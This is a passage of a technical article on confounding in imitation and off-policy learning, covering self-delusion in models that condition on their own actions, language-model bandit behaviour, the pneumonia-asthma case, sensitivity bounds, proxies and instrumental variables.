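In 1,000 first rounds, the expert opens box 1 about 500 times, and it is the right box in 450 of them. Of those 450 openings, 90 give no prize. Of the 50 mistaken openings, 40 give no prize. So when the expert opens box 1 and gets no prize, the expert was probably unlucky rather than mistaken, since box 1 is the right box in 90 of those 130 cases, or 0.69.

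The model had no reason to prefer box 1, so the prize is there in only 250 of the 500 rounds in which it opens that box. It loses 50 of those rounds and 200 of the others, so after a loss, the probability that box 1 is right is 50/250, or 0.20. A model that conditions on its own action puts this probability at 0.69 and picks box 1 again with probability 0.65. With the correct posterior, it would pick box 1 again with probability 0.26.

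Further losses make this worse:

| Losses in a row on box 1 | Probability that box 1 is right, conditioning | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Each choice of box 1 multiplies the odds that it is the right box by nine, because the expert is nine times as likely to open a right box as a wrong one. Each loss only divides those odds by four. If the expert were right 80% of the time, the two effects would cancel, and with a worse expert the losses would outweigh the choices. As in FuzzyBear, a better behaviour policy makes the error larger.

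### Acting on one sampled hypothesis

Over many rounds, the correct rule is to draw the next action from P(a_t+1 | do(a_1, …, a_t), o_1, …, o_t). Past outcomes update the probabilities of the hypotheses about θ, and past actions matter only because they determine which outcomes each hypothesis predicts. A simple way to follow this rule is to sample one hypothesis according to its current probability, then do what the expert would do if it were true. After one loss on box 1, the model would act 20% of the time as though the prize were in that box.

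This procedure is Thompson sampling, a long-established method for balancing exploration and reward. Here the exploration comes from uncertainty about what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues derive the procedure by treating actions as interventions, and report that the resulting policy converges to the expert's under broad conditions.

They illustrated the difference with a five-armed bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among five options with unknown chances of winning. The best arm won 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chose the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. With these numbers, if the model treats its own choice as evidence, choosing an arm and losing still doubles the odds that it is the best arm rather than any given other arm.

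They ran each version three times for 20 rounds. In one of the conditioning runs, the model chose arm 3 in 19 rounds, won five times and never tried the best arm. In another, it settled on arm 2, tried the best arm only once and won, then went back to arm 2. The third run found the best arm. Over the last five rounds, the three conditioning runs chose the best arm 5 times out of 15, compared with 14 out of 15 for the runs that treated actions as interventions. These six short runs only illustrate the argument, which depends mainly on the derivation.

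### Training with an expert on hand

All of this assumes a model that contains θ. A network trained on sequences has no such variable to adjust for, so Ortega and colleagues propose changing the training instead:

1. The agent predicts what the expert would do next.
2. It samples an action from that prediction and carries it out.
3. The expert, who knows θ, reveals what it would have done at that point. Training penalises the agent for having given that action a low probability.
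4. The program discards the expert's action. The environment responds to the agent's action, and training scores the agent's prediction of that response in the ordinary way.

They call the error signal in step 4 factual teaching. They call the one in step 3 counterfactual teaching because it concerns an action that nobody carried out. The histories the agent sees now contain its own uninformed choices. The expert would recommend box 1 in 65 (26%) of the 250 rounds above where the agent opened box 1 and lost, so ordinary fitting produces the right number.

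Recorded demonstrations cannot provide this signal. If the agent picks a different action from the recorded one, the record doesn't show what would have followed. Another record that begins with the agent's action may come from a game with the prize elsewhere. This would be true even if the data contained every possible sequence. In 2021 the authors considered the problem open. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), which credits the discovery of the delusion to Ortega and Braun in 2010, trains a second model to infer the hidden variable from the expert's recorded sequences. The imitator learns with that estimate as an input and, once deployed, infers the variable again from its own experience, so the method's success depends on how accurately the variable is inferred.

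Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, found a way to correct this error without an expert. Their padlock game has 15 switches and a secret code. Ten digits of the code never change, while the other five vary from game to game and are known only to the demonstrators. A small model trained on the demonstrations learned that the lock opens after an expert sets the last switches, so it predicted success after its own guesses too. The researchers then trained it further on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures. The gap between its forecasts and the true chance of opening the lock, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the retraining could not supply the five digits that vary.

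Ortega and colleagues warn, however, that a language model retrained on a web full of its own text will only confirm its delusions. The two claims are compatible because the padlock records include what happened after each guess, whereas a false sentence posted online usually comes with no evidence of what is true.

Developers of language models now use something close to counterfactual teaching. In on-policy self-distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher, often the same model given the solution, indicates what it would have written at each step. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under a standard training objective, the student can do no better than match the teacher's recommendations averaged over the information hidden from the student.

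That average can be worthless. In an example from *PAST* (2026), the task is to write a string of identical bits. The teacher sees a hidden random bit and recommends it at every position, so it always succeeds when it writes the string itself. The student's earlier bits are unrelated to the hidden one, so the average recommendation is a coin flip. The student was already choosing bits that way, so for ten bits it still succeeds only about 0.2% of the time. A student trained on strings written by the teacher would learn to repeat its own first bit and would always succeed. Treating its own action as evidence is harmless there because any constant string passes, so the first bit doesn't have to match a fact about the world.

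### When the problem disappears

If θ is among the model's inputs, the model's own action gives no further information about θ, so conditioning on the action and intervening on it give the same prediction. They also give the same prediction if nothing hidden influenced the expert.

Ortega and colleagues add that in many domains the observations reveal the task soon enough that the problem doesn't matter. Suppose the right box in the noisy game paid out 99% of the time and the wrong one 1%. After one loss on box 1, conditioning would put the probability that box 1 is the right one at 0.08. The correct figure is 0.01, but the model would still switch. The problem is more dangerous when observations are ambiguous, especially if the agent can't collect better ones.

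### How this differs from ordinary confounding

In a footnote, Ortega and colleagues describe self-delusion as unrelated to observational confounding. The works they cite there are about models that learn misleading cues from their inputs, such as a background that happens to go with the right answer. Such a model's predictions fail when the background changes, even if the model never acts.

The prize-or-frog model has learned to predict the expert correctly, and its predictions will stay correct as long as the expert is playing. The error occurs when a program feeds the model's own choice back to it as though the expert had made it, so cleaning up the training data would not help.

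"Unrelated" is still too strong, because the location of the prize is a confounder, like the type of bear in FuzzyBear. Self-delusion adds feedback, because the model chooses its next action based on the mistaken inference and then mistakenly treats that action as further evidence.

### What passive records of experiments can teach

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a model trained only on recordings can learn to find out what its actions do. They trained an agent purely to imitate an expert in games with five variables, A to E, linked by a network of causes that changed every game. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed the effect on the others, then used the results to push a chosen variable as high as possible.

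In the training games, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test games, E depended most strongly on a path through D. The agent carried out the experiments, learned the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the optimal ones than to those of rules based on correlations or a rule of repeating whatever had worked best so far. In a larger version, with a cue marking which five of ten variables mattered, it also experimented correctly on combinations it had never seen.

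They then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The task was to work out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. Given four worked examples covering two of these properties, the model could generalise to the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

This result is consistent with the two-box problem because the two experts start with different knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues' expert starts without knowing the hidden network, so its first actions follow a fixed routine that doesn't depend on the network, and its later actions depend on recorded results. The actions therefore carry no information that is missing from the record, and an imitator can safely condition on them. The prize-or-frog expert already knows the answer, so its records contain no examples of finding it. By the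 same logic, a log of a programmer hunting for a bug should be better training material than a log of a programmer who already knew where it was.

A model that imitates a teacher can fail to learn how to seek information the teacher already has. In *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), a vision model learns from a teacher that receives a close-up of the relevant part of an image. The student could get the same close-up by calling a tool, but imitation teaches it what to answer given the close-up, not when or where to look. In practice, the student calls the tool less.

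Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, or that confounding is no longer a challenge. Their agents had to be able to intervene when tested, and their networks of causes were small. Later language models can run such experiments, though their training is no longer purely passive. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) had six of these models choose their own tests to work out which of four objects switched on a machine. gpt-5 solved all 24 cases when either of two objects was enough, and 22 when both were needed. The weakest model, deepseek-chat, solved 11 and 1 respectively.

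### Causal world models for language-model agents

An agent that handles a customer's order may have to coordinate separate payment and shipping services. It could learn from past orders that shipping follows a payment update, and still predict the wrong result when it changes the payment itself. Song and Cai (2027) study this situation in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, a conference paper released early, in October 2026. They prove that, for a linear system with a hidden confounder, even the best observational predictor has extra squared error under intervention, and that this extra error grows with the square of the confounder's strength.

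Their alternative, CausalCompose, models each service separately and looks for links between services. It accepts a link if a response in one service repeatedly follows an action in another, in a consistent direction and after a consistent delay. It then follows these links to predict the effects of a proposed action, and has the agent revise actions that lack a prerequisite.

In a simulation, raising the strength of the hidden factor from 0 to 1 increased the sequence model's squared error from 0.043 to 16.3. A model given the true causal links stayed at 0.040. The advantage shrank when the observed variables revealed more about the hidden factor, much as Ortega and colleagues would predict. Song and Cai also measured success on household tasks in a text-based simulator, ALFWorld, and on customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench:

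| World model given to the agent | Household (%) | Retail (%) | Airline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Learned from sequences | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| True causal links | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| CausalCompose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

On the household and retail tasks, the sequence model did worse than no world model. But the true links did not produce the best score anywhere, so correct causal links alone can't explain the results. Presentation also mattered. In a separate τ-bench comparison, highlighting the current goal raised success with the true links from 45% to 75% without changing the links. Song and Cai conclude that causal models help when the links can be identified from the data and the agent can use them while making a decision.

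The simulation is much stronger evidence about confounding than the benchmarks are. The household test has 134 tasks, so each success rate has a standard error of about four percentage points, and nobody has shown that a hidden factor caused the sequence model's failures. CausalCompose also treats every executed action as an intervention, even though a language model chose those actions in response to its situation. A hidden common cause could produce the same repeated pattern, with the same delay, as a real effect. The link-recovery theorem guarantees that enough trials will find the true links, but it doesn't limit the false ones.

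### Do language models take their own words as evidence?

A language model's past actions are the words it has written. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that can't identify who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In human writing, a confident attribution usually means the writer knew, so the model continues as though Maxwell wrote the paper. Ortega and colleagues suggest that a model would need to learn two versions of each word, one for reading it and one for producing it.

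In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) report the clearest parallel to the bandit experiment. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models histories of a ten-armed bandit with randomly chosen actions, then repeated the last action up to 100 times. The repetitions carried no information about which arm was best. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, although it still explored too little. They suspect that this habit, like the copying of past actions in other imitators, comes from supervised pre-training. They also found that reinforcement learning increased exploration.

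In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 play 100 rounds with two arms that each gave a reward 25% of the time. At the least random setting, the models switched arms after only 3% to 9% of losses, and in at least 90% of runs they chose one arm at least 80% of the time. A self-deluded model would behave this way, but so would a model that learned slowly and always took the option that was slightly ahead. Wang and colleagues' fitted model supports the second explanation. Separating the two would require an experiment that presents the same history once as the model's own choices and once as an informed expert's choices.

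Stubbornness in bandit tasks is not a general property of language models, however. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that people were more likely than language models to repeat their previous choice, and that models without a reasoning step explored more at random.

A model's own output can also mislead it about who is acting. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game of three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among random players, two-thirds of the winners began with a heart, because most of those who began with a diamond later played a heart and lost. A model that imitates winners therefore begins with a heart two-thirds of the time. It picks its first card as if a random player would pick the rest, although the model itself would follow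 a diamond with two more and win.

Something similar may explain a finding in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). Models kept a running total over many turns, and the researchers replaced the earlier answers in the history with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. In human text, a history full of mistakes is a sign that the writer will make more. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training directs a model towards succeeding at the task instead of producing the most likely continuation of the text. Those models also didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have avoided the bad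 evidence without learning to discount it.

Reasoning doesn't always remove the effect. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10% to 20%. The errors in the new answers were similar in structure to those in the failed attempts. Telling the models that the attempts were wrong did not fully solve the problem.

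To discount its own words, a model would at least have to distinguish them from other people's. Ortega and colleagues compare this to the way the brain sends its sensory system a copy of each movement command, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for a similar signal by putting an out-of-place word into a model's reply. The model normally said the word was an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intentional when the researchers also inserted the matching concept into its earlier internal activity. This is evidence that the model keeps an internal record of what it was about to write, though the experiment did not test whether it uses that record when drawing conclusions from its own text.

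## Medical records in which treatment depended on unrecorded information

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One program, which learned readable if-then rules, produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

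The rule reflected a real pattern. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. Without aggressive treatment, their risk is much higher than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthma patients home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

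### Accurate for insurers, unsafe for admissions

The model in this case received the context, asthma, but not the action, which was the care each patient got. Its prediction therefore averages over whatever doctors did:

P(death | asthma) = Σ_a P(a | asthma) × P(death | a, asthma)

Suppose that 95% of patients with asthma went to intensive care, where 5% died, and the other 5% stayed at home, where 30% died. A model would predict a risk of 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0625, which would be right as long as doctors kept admitting these patients. But the relevant risk in deciding whether to send one of them home is 0.30.

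Whether the model is correct therefore depends on its use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the unrepaired version a good model for health insurers, who need to know what will happen under existing care. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

Recording each patient's care would not be enough if almost nobody with asthma stayed at home, because the data would lack overlap. Caruana considers it unethical to collect the missing data, because that would mean withholding care from high-risk patients.

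Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original project. On one dataset, a network ranked a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. They assumed that the network had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew ways to remove it, but they couldn't see what else the network had learned. It might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they too received aggressive treatment. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing the sign of the asthma weight or setting it to zero.

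Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of the patients, 10.86% of whom had died. Their new model adds up a separate curve for each of 46 features and a few terms for pairs of features, all of which a doctor can inspect. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression on held-out patients, with a ranking score of 0.857 against 0.843. It again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports the same pattern for heart disease. Nobody had noticed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease in the 1990s, because the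 rule-learning program produced no rules about them.

An expert can repair the new model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. To do so, the expert must find the pattern implausible and know how hospitals treat such patients. The redrawn value is the expert's judgement, since the data can't show how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma who stay at home. A held-out test won't reveal the error, because the test patients received the same kind of care, so the asthma term improves the score. Deleting the asthma column and retraining may not remove the pattern, because a flexible model could recover part of it from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also among the 46 features.

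### When the doctor's reason is missing from the record

The asthma pattern was visible because the records showed which patients had asthma, but doctors also act on information that nobody records. The pneumonia data contain a sign of this. The model assigned a lower risk to patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can reveal kidney damage. Caruana and colleagues think this is because doctors tended not to order the test for patients who seemed healthy.

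When medical records omit the reasons for treatment decisions, a program that learns from them may give dangerous advice. Liao and colleagues mention the move to comfort care, when doctors stop trying to cure a dying patient and withdraw treatment. If the records don't show this move, the program may recommend withdrawing treatment from patients who could recover.

They call the one-decision version of the problem a confounded contextual bandit. In an ordinary contextual bandit, a program receives information about a case, chooses an action, observes the outcome and moves on to an unrelated case. In the confounded version, the doctor who made the recorded choices also saw a factor that affected the outcome but was not recorded, and the new policy will have to choose without it.

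The worked example of hard and easy cases becomes a confounded contextual bandit if someone deletes the difficulty column. Half of the 1,000 cases received treatment, and 54% of those succeeded. To find out what would happen if everyone received treatment, an analyst also needs to know how the other half would have done with it. Call their success rate q:

P(success | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × q

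With a million records, the analyst would know the 0.54 almost exactly but nothing about q, because the records don't show how untreated cases would have fared with treatment. In the original table, nine in ten untreated cases were easy, so q is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.86, and the success rate for treating everyone is 0.70. Without the difficulty column, the records fit any other value of q between 0 and 1 equally well. An estimate therefore requires an assumption about q or another source of data.

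### Limiting how much the missing factor matters

Sensitivity analysis asks how far the answer could move if an unrecorded factor had influenced treatment up to some limit. A common version, the marginal sensitivity model, expresses the limit as a number Γ (gamma), which is at least 1. It compares the odds of treatment given everything the doctor knew with the odds given only the record:

1/Γ ≤ (odds given the record and the missing factor) / (odds given the record alone) ≤ Γ

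If Γ is 1, the missing factor did not affect treatment. In the worked example, when difficulty is left out, the recorded propensity is 0.5, so the recorded odds are 1. The true odds were 9 for hard cases and 1/9 for easy ones, so the correct limit is Γ = 9.

The limit on the odds also limits the weights in inverse propensity weighting. With a recorded propensity of 0.5, the true propensity of any case must lie between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ), so its weight lies between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ. The weights of the treated cases must also average 2, because 500 treated cases represent 1,000, and the same is true of the untreated cases. The analyst looks for the weights within these limits that give the lowest and highest estimated success rates.

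For Γ = 9, the weights run from 1.11 to 10. The lowest success rate with treatment comes from giving every success the smallest weight and letting the failures make up the rest. The highest comes from giving every failure the smallest weight:

Lowest, treated: 0.54 × 1.11 / 2 = 0.30

Highest, treated: 1 − 0.46 × 1.11 / 2 = 0.74

Lowest, untreated: 0.76 × 1.11 / 2 = 0.42

Highest, untreated: 1 − 0.24 × 1.11 / 2 = 0.87

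The effect of treatment therefore lies between 0.30 − 0.87 = −0.57 and 0.74 − 0.42 = +0.32. This range includes the true effect of +0.10, but it is too wide to show whether treatment helps or harms.

For Γ = 1.5, the weights range only from 1.67 to 2.5. The same steps give 0.45 to 0.62 with treatment and at most 0.80 without it. They need one change to give the lowest value without treatment. Only 24% of untreated cases failed, and even at the largest weight these failures make up 0.24 × 2.5 / 2 = 0.30 of the total, so the success rate can't fall below 0.70.

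| Limit | Success with treatment | Success without treatment | Effect of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 | 0.54 | 0.76 | −0.22 |
| Γ = 1.5 | 0.45 to 0.62 | 0.70 to 0.80 | −0.35 to −0.08 |
| Γ = 9 | 0.30 to 0.74 | 0.42 to 0.87 | −0.57 to +0.32 |
| No limit | 0.27 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.88 | −0.61 to +0.39 |

At Γ = 1.5, the whole range is negative and excludes the true effect. An analyst who thought 1.5 was generous would report that treatment does harm even after allowing for unrecorded factors. With no limit on Γ, q can be anything from 0 to 1, and the range for the effect is one unit wide and includes zero. This is true of any yes-or-no outcome, so records alone can never show whether such a treatment works.

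The value of Γ at which the conclusion changes is often more useful to report. Here, the range first reaches zero at a Γ of about 1.9, so the finding that treatment does harm holds only if the missing factor less than doubles the odds of treatment. The range reaches the true effect at about 2.5, well below the true limit of 9, because the bounds allow for a missing factor that predicts the outcome much better than difficulty does.

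Analysts can't estimate Γ from the data, so they often drop a recorded factor, such as age, and see how much the odds of treatment change without it. They assume that the missing factor is probably no stronger than the recorded ones. This assumption fails if doctors relied mainly on unrecorded bedside observations.

### Choosing a policy by its worst case

A program can use these ranges to choose the policy with the best worst case. In the worked example at Γ = 9, treating everyone could give a success rate as low as 0.30 and treating nobody could give one as low as 0.42, so the program will treat nobody. This is the wrong choice, because its actual success rate will be 0.60, which is above the guaranteed minimum of 0.42 but below the 0.70 that treating everyone would have given.

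A more cautious rule is to change nothing unless the new policy is sure to be an improvement. The analyst can read the success rate of existing practice, 0.65, from the records. At Γ = 9, neither alternative is sure to beat it, so the doctors continue to choose treatments. At Γ = 1.5, treating nobody appears to guarantee a success rate of at least 0.70, but a manager who adopted that policy would lower the rate to 0.60.

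Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding*, improve on earlier ways of finding the policy with the best worst case. Their bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower range is valid under the same assumptions. They calculate the worst case with a formula, whereas the earlier method by Kallus and Zhou had to search for the worst weights and the best policy at the same time. The new estimator also corrects for errors in the fitted propensities and outcome models, and it has the lowest variance possible for an unbiased estimator.

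They tested it on simulated patients with one recorded feature, one hidden yes-or-no factor and two treatments. The scores below show how much each learned policy improved the outcome compared with choosing treatments at random. The robust methods received the true value of Γ.

| True Γ | Standard weighting | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
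| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Ignoring the hidden factor worked best when the factor was weak, because caution reduces performance, but it was nearly useless by Γ = 8. In a separate test where the true Γ was 7, the new method still beat a standard one when the researchers gave it values as high as 100.

They also used the International Stroke Trial, which had randomly assigned patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. The randomization let them estimate how any policy would have performed. They then introduced confounding by deleting from the training data 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, and then removing the blood pressure column. The remaining data looked as if doctors had favoured aspirin for patients with high blood pressure.

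The new method found the best policy of those compared, measured by time to death, with Γ set to 24. It did badly at very small values of Γ. But if the four groups were equal in size, the deletions changed the odds of any one treatment by a factor of about three at most, so the setting that yields the best policy is a poor guide to the amount of confounding. Hess and colleagues could see which setting worked by checking against a randomized trial, which a hospital with only its own records could not do.

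### Bounds as hints for a robot that can still practise

Bounds widen further when each decision affects the next, as in a long course of treatment or the movements of a robot. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, found a use for bounds that doesn't require them to be narrow. A robot with a full set of sensors recorded the data, and a robot that lacks some of those sensors has to learn the same task, so the missing readings are the confounders.

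The method calculates the highest value that a situation s could have, given the records. For each action a, it uses the recorded results for the share of cases in which the first robot took that action, and assumes the best possible result for the rest:

Highest value of a in s = P(a | s) × (recorded reward + later value) + P(not a | s) × (largest possible reward + best later value)

For a single decision, this is the "no limit" calculation above. In the worked example, it gives 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.77 for treatment.

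The new robot practises the task and receives a small bonus for moving from situations with low values to situations with high ones, instead of using these values to choose its actions. A bad estimate can slow the robot's learning, but a result from the 1990s shows that bonuses of this form don't change which behaviour is best. The researchers approximated several terms in the calculation to make it feasible for continuous movements, so the proof that the values are upper bounds no longer strictly applies.

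They tested 18 combinations of a simulated task and a set of missing sensors. One task was Hopper, in which a one-legged robot hops forward. An ordinary learner scored 1,450 on average without the angle of the robot's thigh joint, less than half its score with every sensor. With the bonuses, it scored 2,762. When all four angles of the robot's torso and joints were missing, it scored about 305 with or without the bonuses. Scores varied widely between runs, and each setting had only five runs.

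Across the 18 combinations, the bonuses raised the average score by 29% relative to the ordinary learner, but the median by only 9%. They gave the highest score in eight combinations, and a network with a memory of past readings did best in five others. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, that network scored 7,957 without the angle of the robot's front tip, compared with 2,055 for the bonuses. The robot can work out some missing readings from past ones, such as a speed from successive positions. But the memory network did badly on the more complex tasks, and its median score was 11% below the ordinary learner's.

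### Proxies for the missing factor

Suppose that the records in the worked example omit difficulty but contain two proxies for it: whether a nurse flagged the case and whether the patient used a walking aid. Each of these is true of 80% of hard cases and 20% of easy ones. Among cases of equal difficulty, they are unrelated to each other, to the treatment and to the outcome. The expected figures are:

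| Action | Nurse's flag | Cases | Success rate | Share with a walking aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | Yes | 370 | 0.511 | 0.784 |
| Treated | No | 130 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| Untreated | Yes | 130 | 0.677 | 0.385 |
| Untreated | No | 370 | 0.789 | 0.216 |

Back-door adjustment using the flag in place of difficulty leaves much of the confounding, because some flagged cases are easy and some unflagged cases are hard. Half of all cases have a flag, so the adjustment gives (0.511 + 0.623) / 2 = 0.57 with treatment and (0.677 + 0.789) / 2 = 0.73 without it. The estimated effect is −0.17, which is closer to the truth than −0.22 but still has the wrong sign.

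Using both proxies gives the right answer. Among treated cases, the success rate and the share with a walking aid both change linearly with the share of hard cases. From the flagged group to the unflagged group, the walking-aid share falls by 0.168 and the success rate rises by 0.112, or two-thirds as much. Extending this line from a walking-aid share of 0.615 to 0.5, the share in the whole population, raises the success rate from 0.623 to 0.70, which is the true figure for treating everyone. The same steps for untreated cases give 0.60.

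The calculation doesn't require a record of difficulty or knowledge of how accurate the proxies were. But it divides one small difference by another, which magnifies chance errors. With only 130 treated cases lacking a flag, their success rate alone has a standard error of about 0.04.

Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*, set out the conditions the proxies must meet when decisions are made in sequence. One proxy, like the walking aid, must be related to the missing factor but not to the action once everything the decision-maker knew is taken into account. The other, like the flag, must have no link of its own to the outcome or to the first proxy. For this second proxy, the paper uses the previous observation and action, both of which are already in any sequence of records. The last condition, completeness, requires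 the proxies to reflect every relevant variation in the missing factor. It would fail if nurses flagged patients at random, because the flagged and unflagged groups would then be the same and there would be no line to extend.

A survey by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, includes a simulation of drug dosing. Each patient has a hidden sensitivity U between 0 and 1, and the best dose is 1 − U. The simulated doctor relies on a biased guess of U, while the record contains a proxy for U, a noisy but unbiased measurement. The researchers trained two policies on 10,000 records. The one that used the measurement earned an average reward of 0.703, compared with 0.431 for the one that didn't. Across this and two similar problems, a model that used the measurement predicted rewards with an average error of about 0.20, compared with 0.39 without it.

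Most of that gain may come from access to the measurement rather than from correcting for confounding. If sensitivities are spread evenly, the best single dose for everyone is 0.5, which misses a patient's ideal dose by 0.25 on average, even with perfect knowledge of what each dose does. The measurement had a typical error of 0.1, so a policy that used it to adjust each patient's dose could do much better. A fairer test would give both policies the measurement and correct for confounding in only one. The method also conditions on the measurement as though it were the hidden sensitivity, the shortcut that gave the wrong sign above. It works better here because the measurement is much more accurate than the nurse's flag.

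### Instruments and transfer between populations

An instrument is a variable that influences the action, is unrelated to the missing factor, and affects the outcome only through the action. Suppose a clinic assigns patients at random to a cautious doctor, who treats 40% of them, or a keen one, who treats 60%. Both doctors treat hard cases more often. In the worked example, treatment adds 0.10 to anyone's chance of success, so the keen doctor's patients succeed 66% of the time and the cautious doctor's 64%. Dividing the difference in success rates by the difference in treatment rates gives 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10, the true effect.

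This takes more data when the instrument has less influence on treatment. If the doctors treated 49% and 51% of their patients, the analyst would have to detect a difference in success rates of 0.002. When the treatment helps some patients more than others, the ratio describes only the patients whose treatment depended on which doctor they saw, unless the analyst makes further assumptions.

Liao and colleagues use instruments in a setting where the patients a hospital wants to treat may also differ from those in the available records. In their main example, patients in one set of records respond to treatment as patients in the target hospital do, but a measured characteristic W, which treatment doesn't affect, is distributed differently. A second set matches the target hospital's distribution of W but not its patients' responses to treatment. An unrecorded factor influences treatment, W and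 outcome throughout. The method uses instruments to estimate, from the first set, how the outcome depends on treatment and W, then averages the result over the values of W in the second.

In their simulation, they knew the true effects and could measure the error of each estimate as the number of records from each source rose from 250 to 16,000. The error of the full method fell from about 1.7 to 0.085. They also tested versions with parts removed, and the error of each stopped falling at some point:

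| Version | Error at which it levelled off |
|---|---|
| Instruments, first source only | 0.24 |
| Both sources in their proper roles, no instruments | 0.30 |
| Both sources pooled, no correction | 0.31 |
| Instruments, second source only | 0.37 |

Extra data helped only the method that corrected for both problems. But with 250 records per source, its error was several times the error at which the worst of the other methods settled, so a small hospital might do better with a biased method. The simulation also met every assumption by design, including the one about which parts of each source match the target.

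### What each method asks the analyst to believe

| Method | Extra data | What has to be true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | None | The missing factor shifts the odds of treatment by no more than Γ | A range |
| Proxies | Usually two measurements related to the missing factor | Treatment doesn't affect one, the other has no separate link to the outcome, and together they capture the factor | One estimate |
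| Instruments | Something that shifts treatment | It is unrelated to the missing factor and affects the outcome only through treatment | One estimate |

The same column in a dataset can look suitable for more than one of these roles. Li, Han and colleagues give the choice of doctor or hospital as an example of a possible proxy, a variable that is correlated with the outcome but not affected by the treatment. Other analysts might use the hospital as an instrument because hospitals differ in how readily they treat. It can't be both, because a proxy of this kind must be related to the missing factor and must not influence treatment, while an instrument must influence treatment and be unrelated to the missing factor. If sicker patients choose hospitals that treat more readily, the hospital is unsuitable for either role.

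Records can show whether an instrument shifts treatment, but usually not whether it is unrelated to a factor that nobody measured. Bounds require the weakest assumptions, so da Costa Cunha and colleagues warn that they may be too wide to guide a decision. They can still be used to check the other methods. In the worked example, the two proxies give an effect of +0.10, which lies outside the bounds for any Γ below about 2.5. An analyst who believes that the missing factor could multiply the odds of treatment by at most 1.5 can't also accept the proxy estimate, and has to find out which assumption is wrong.

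## A feedback controller and a delivery platform where the fitted effect had the wrong sign

The medical records left out something the doctors knew. A model can also get the sign of an effect wrong when it receives everything the behaviour policy used. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a ball that moves steadily to the right while a controller tries to keep it near a horizontal line at height 62.5. If y is the ball's height and a is the upward force, then on average:

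a = (62.5 − y) / 15

next height = y + a

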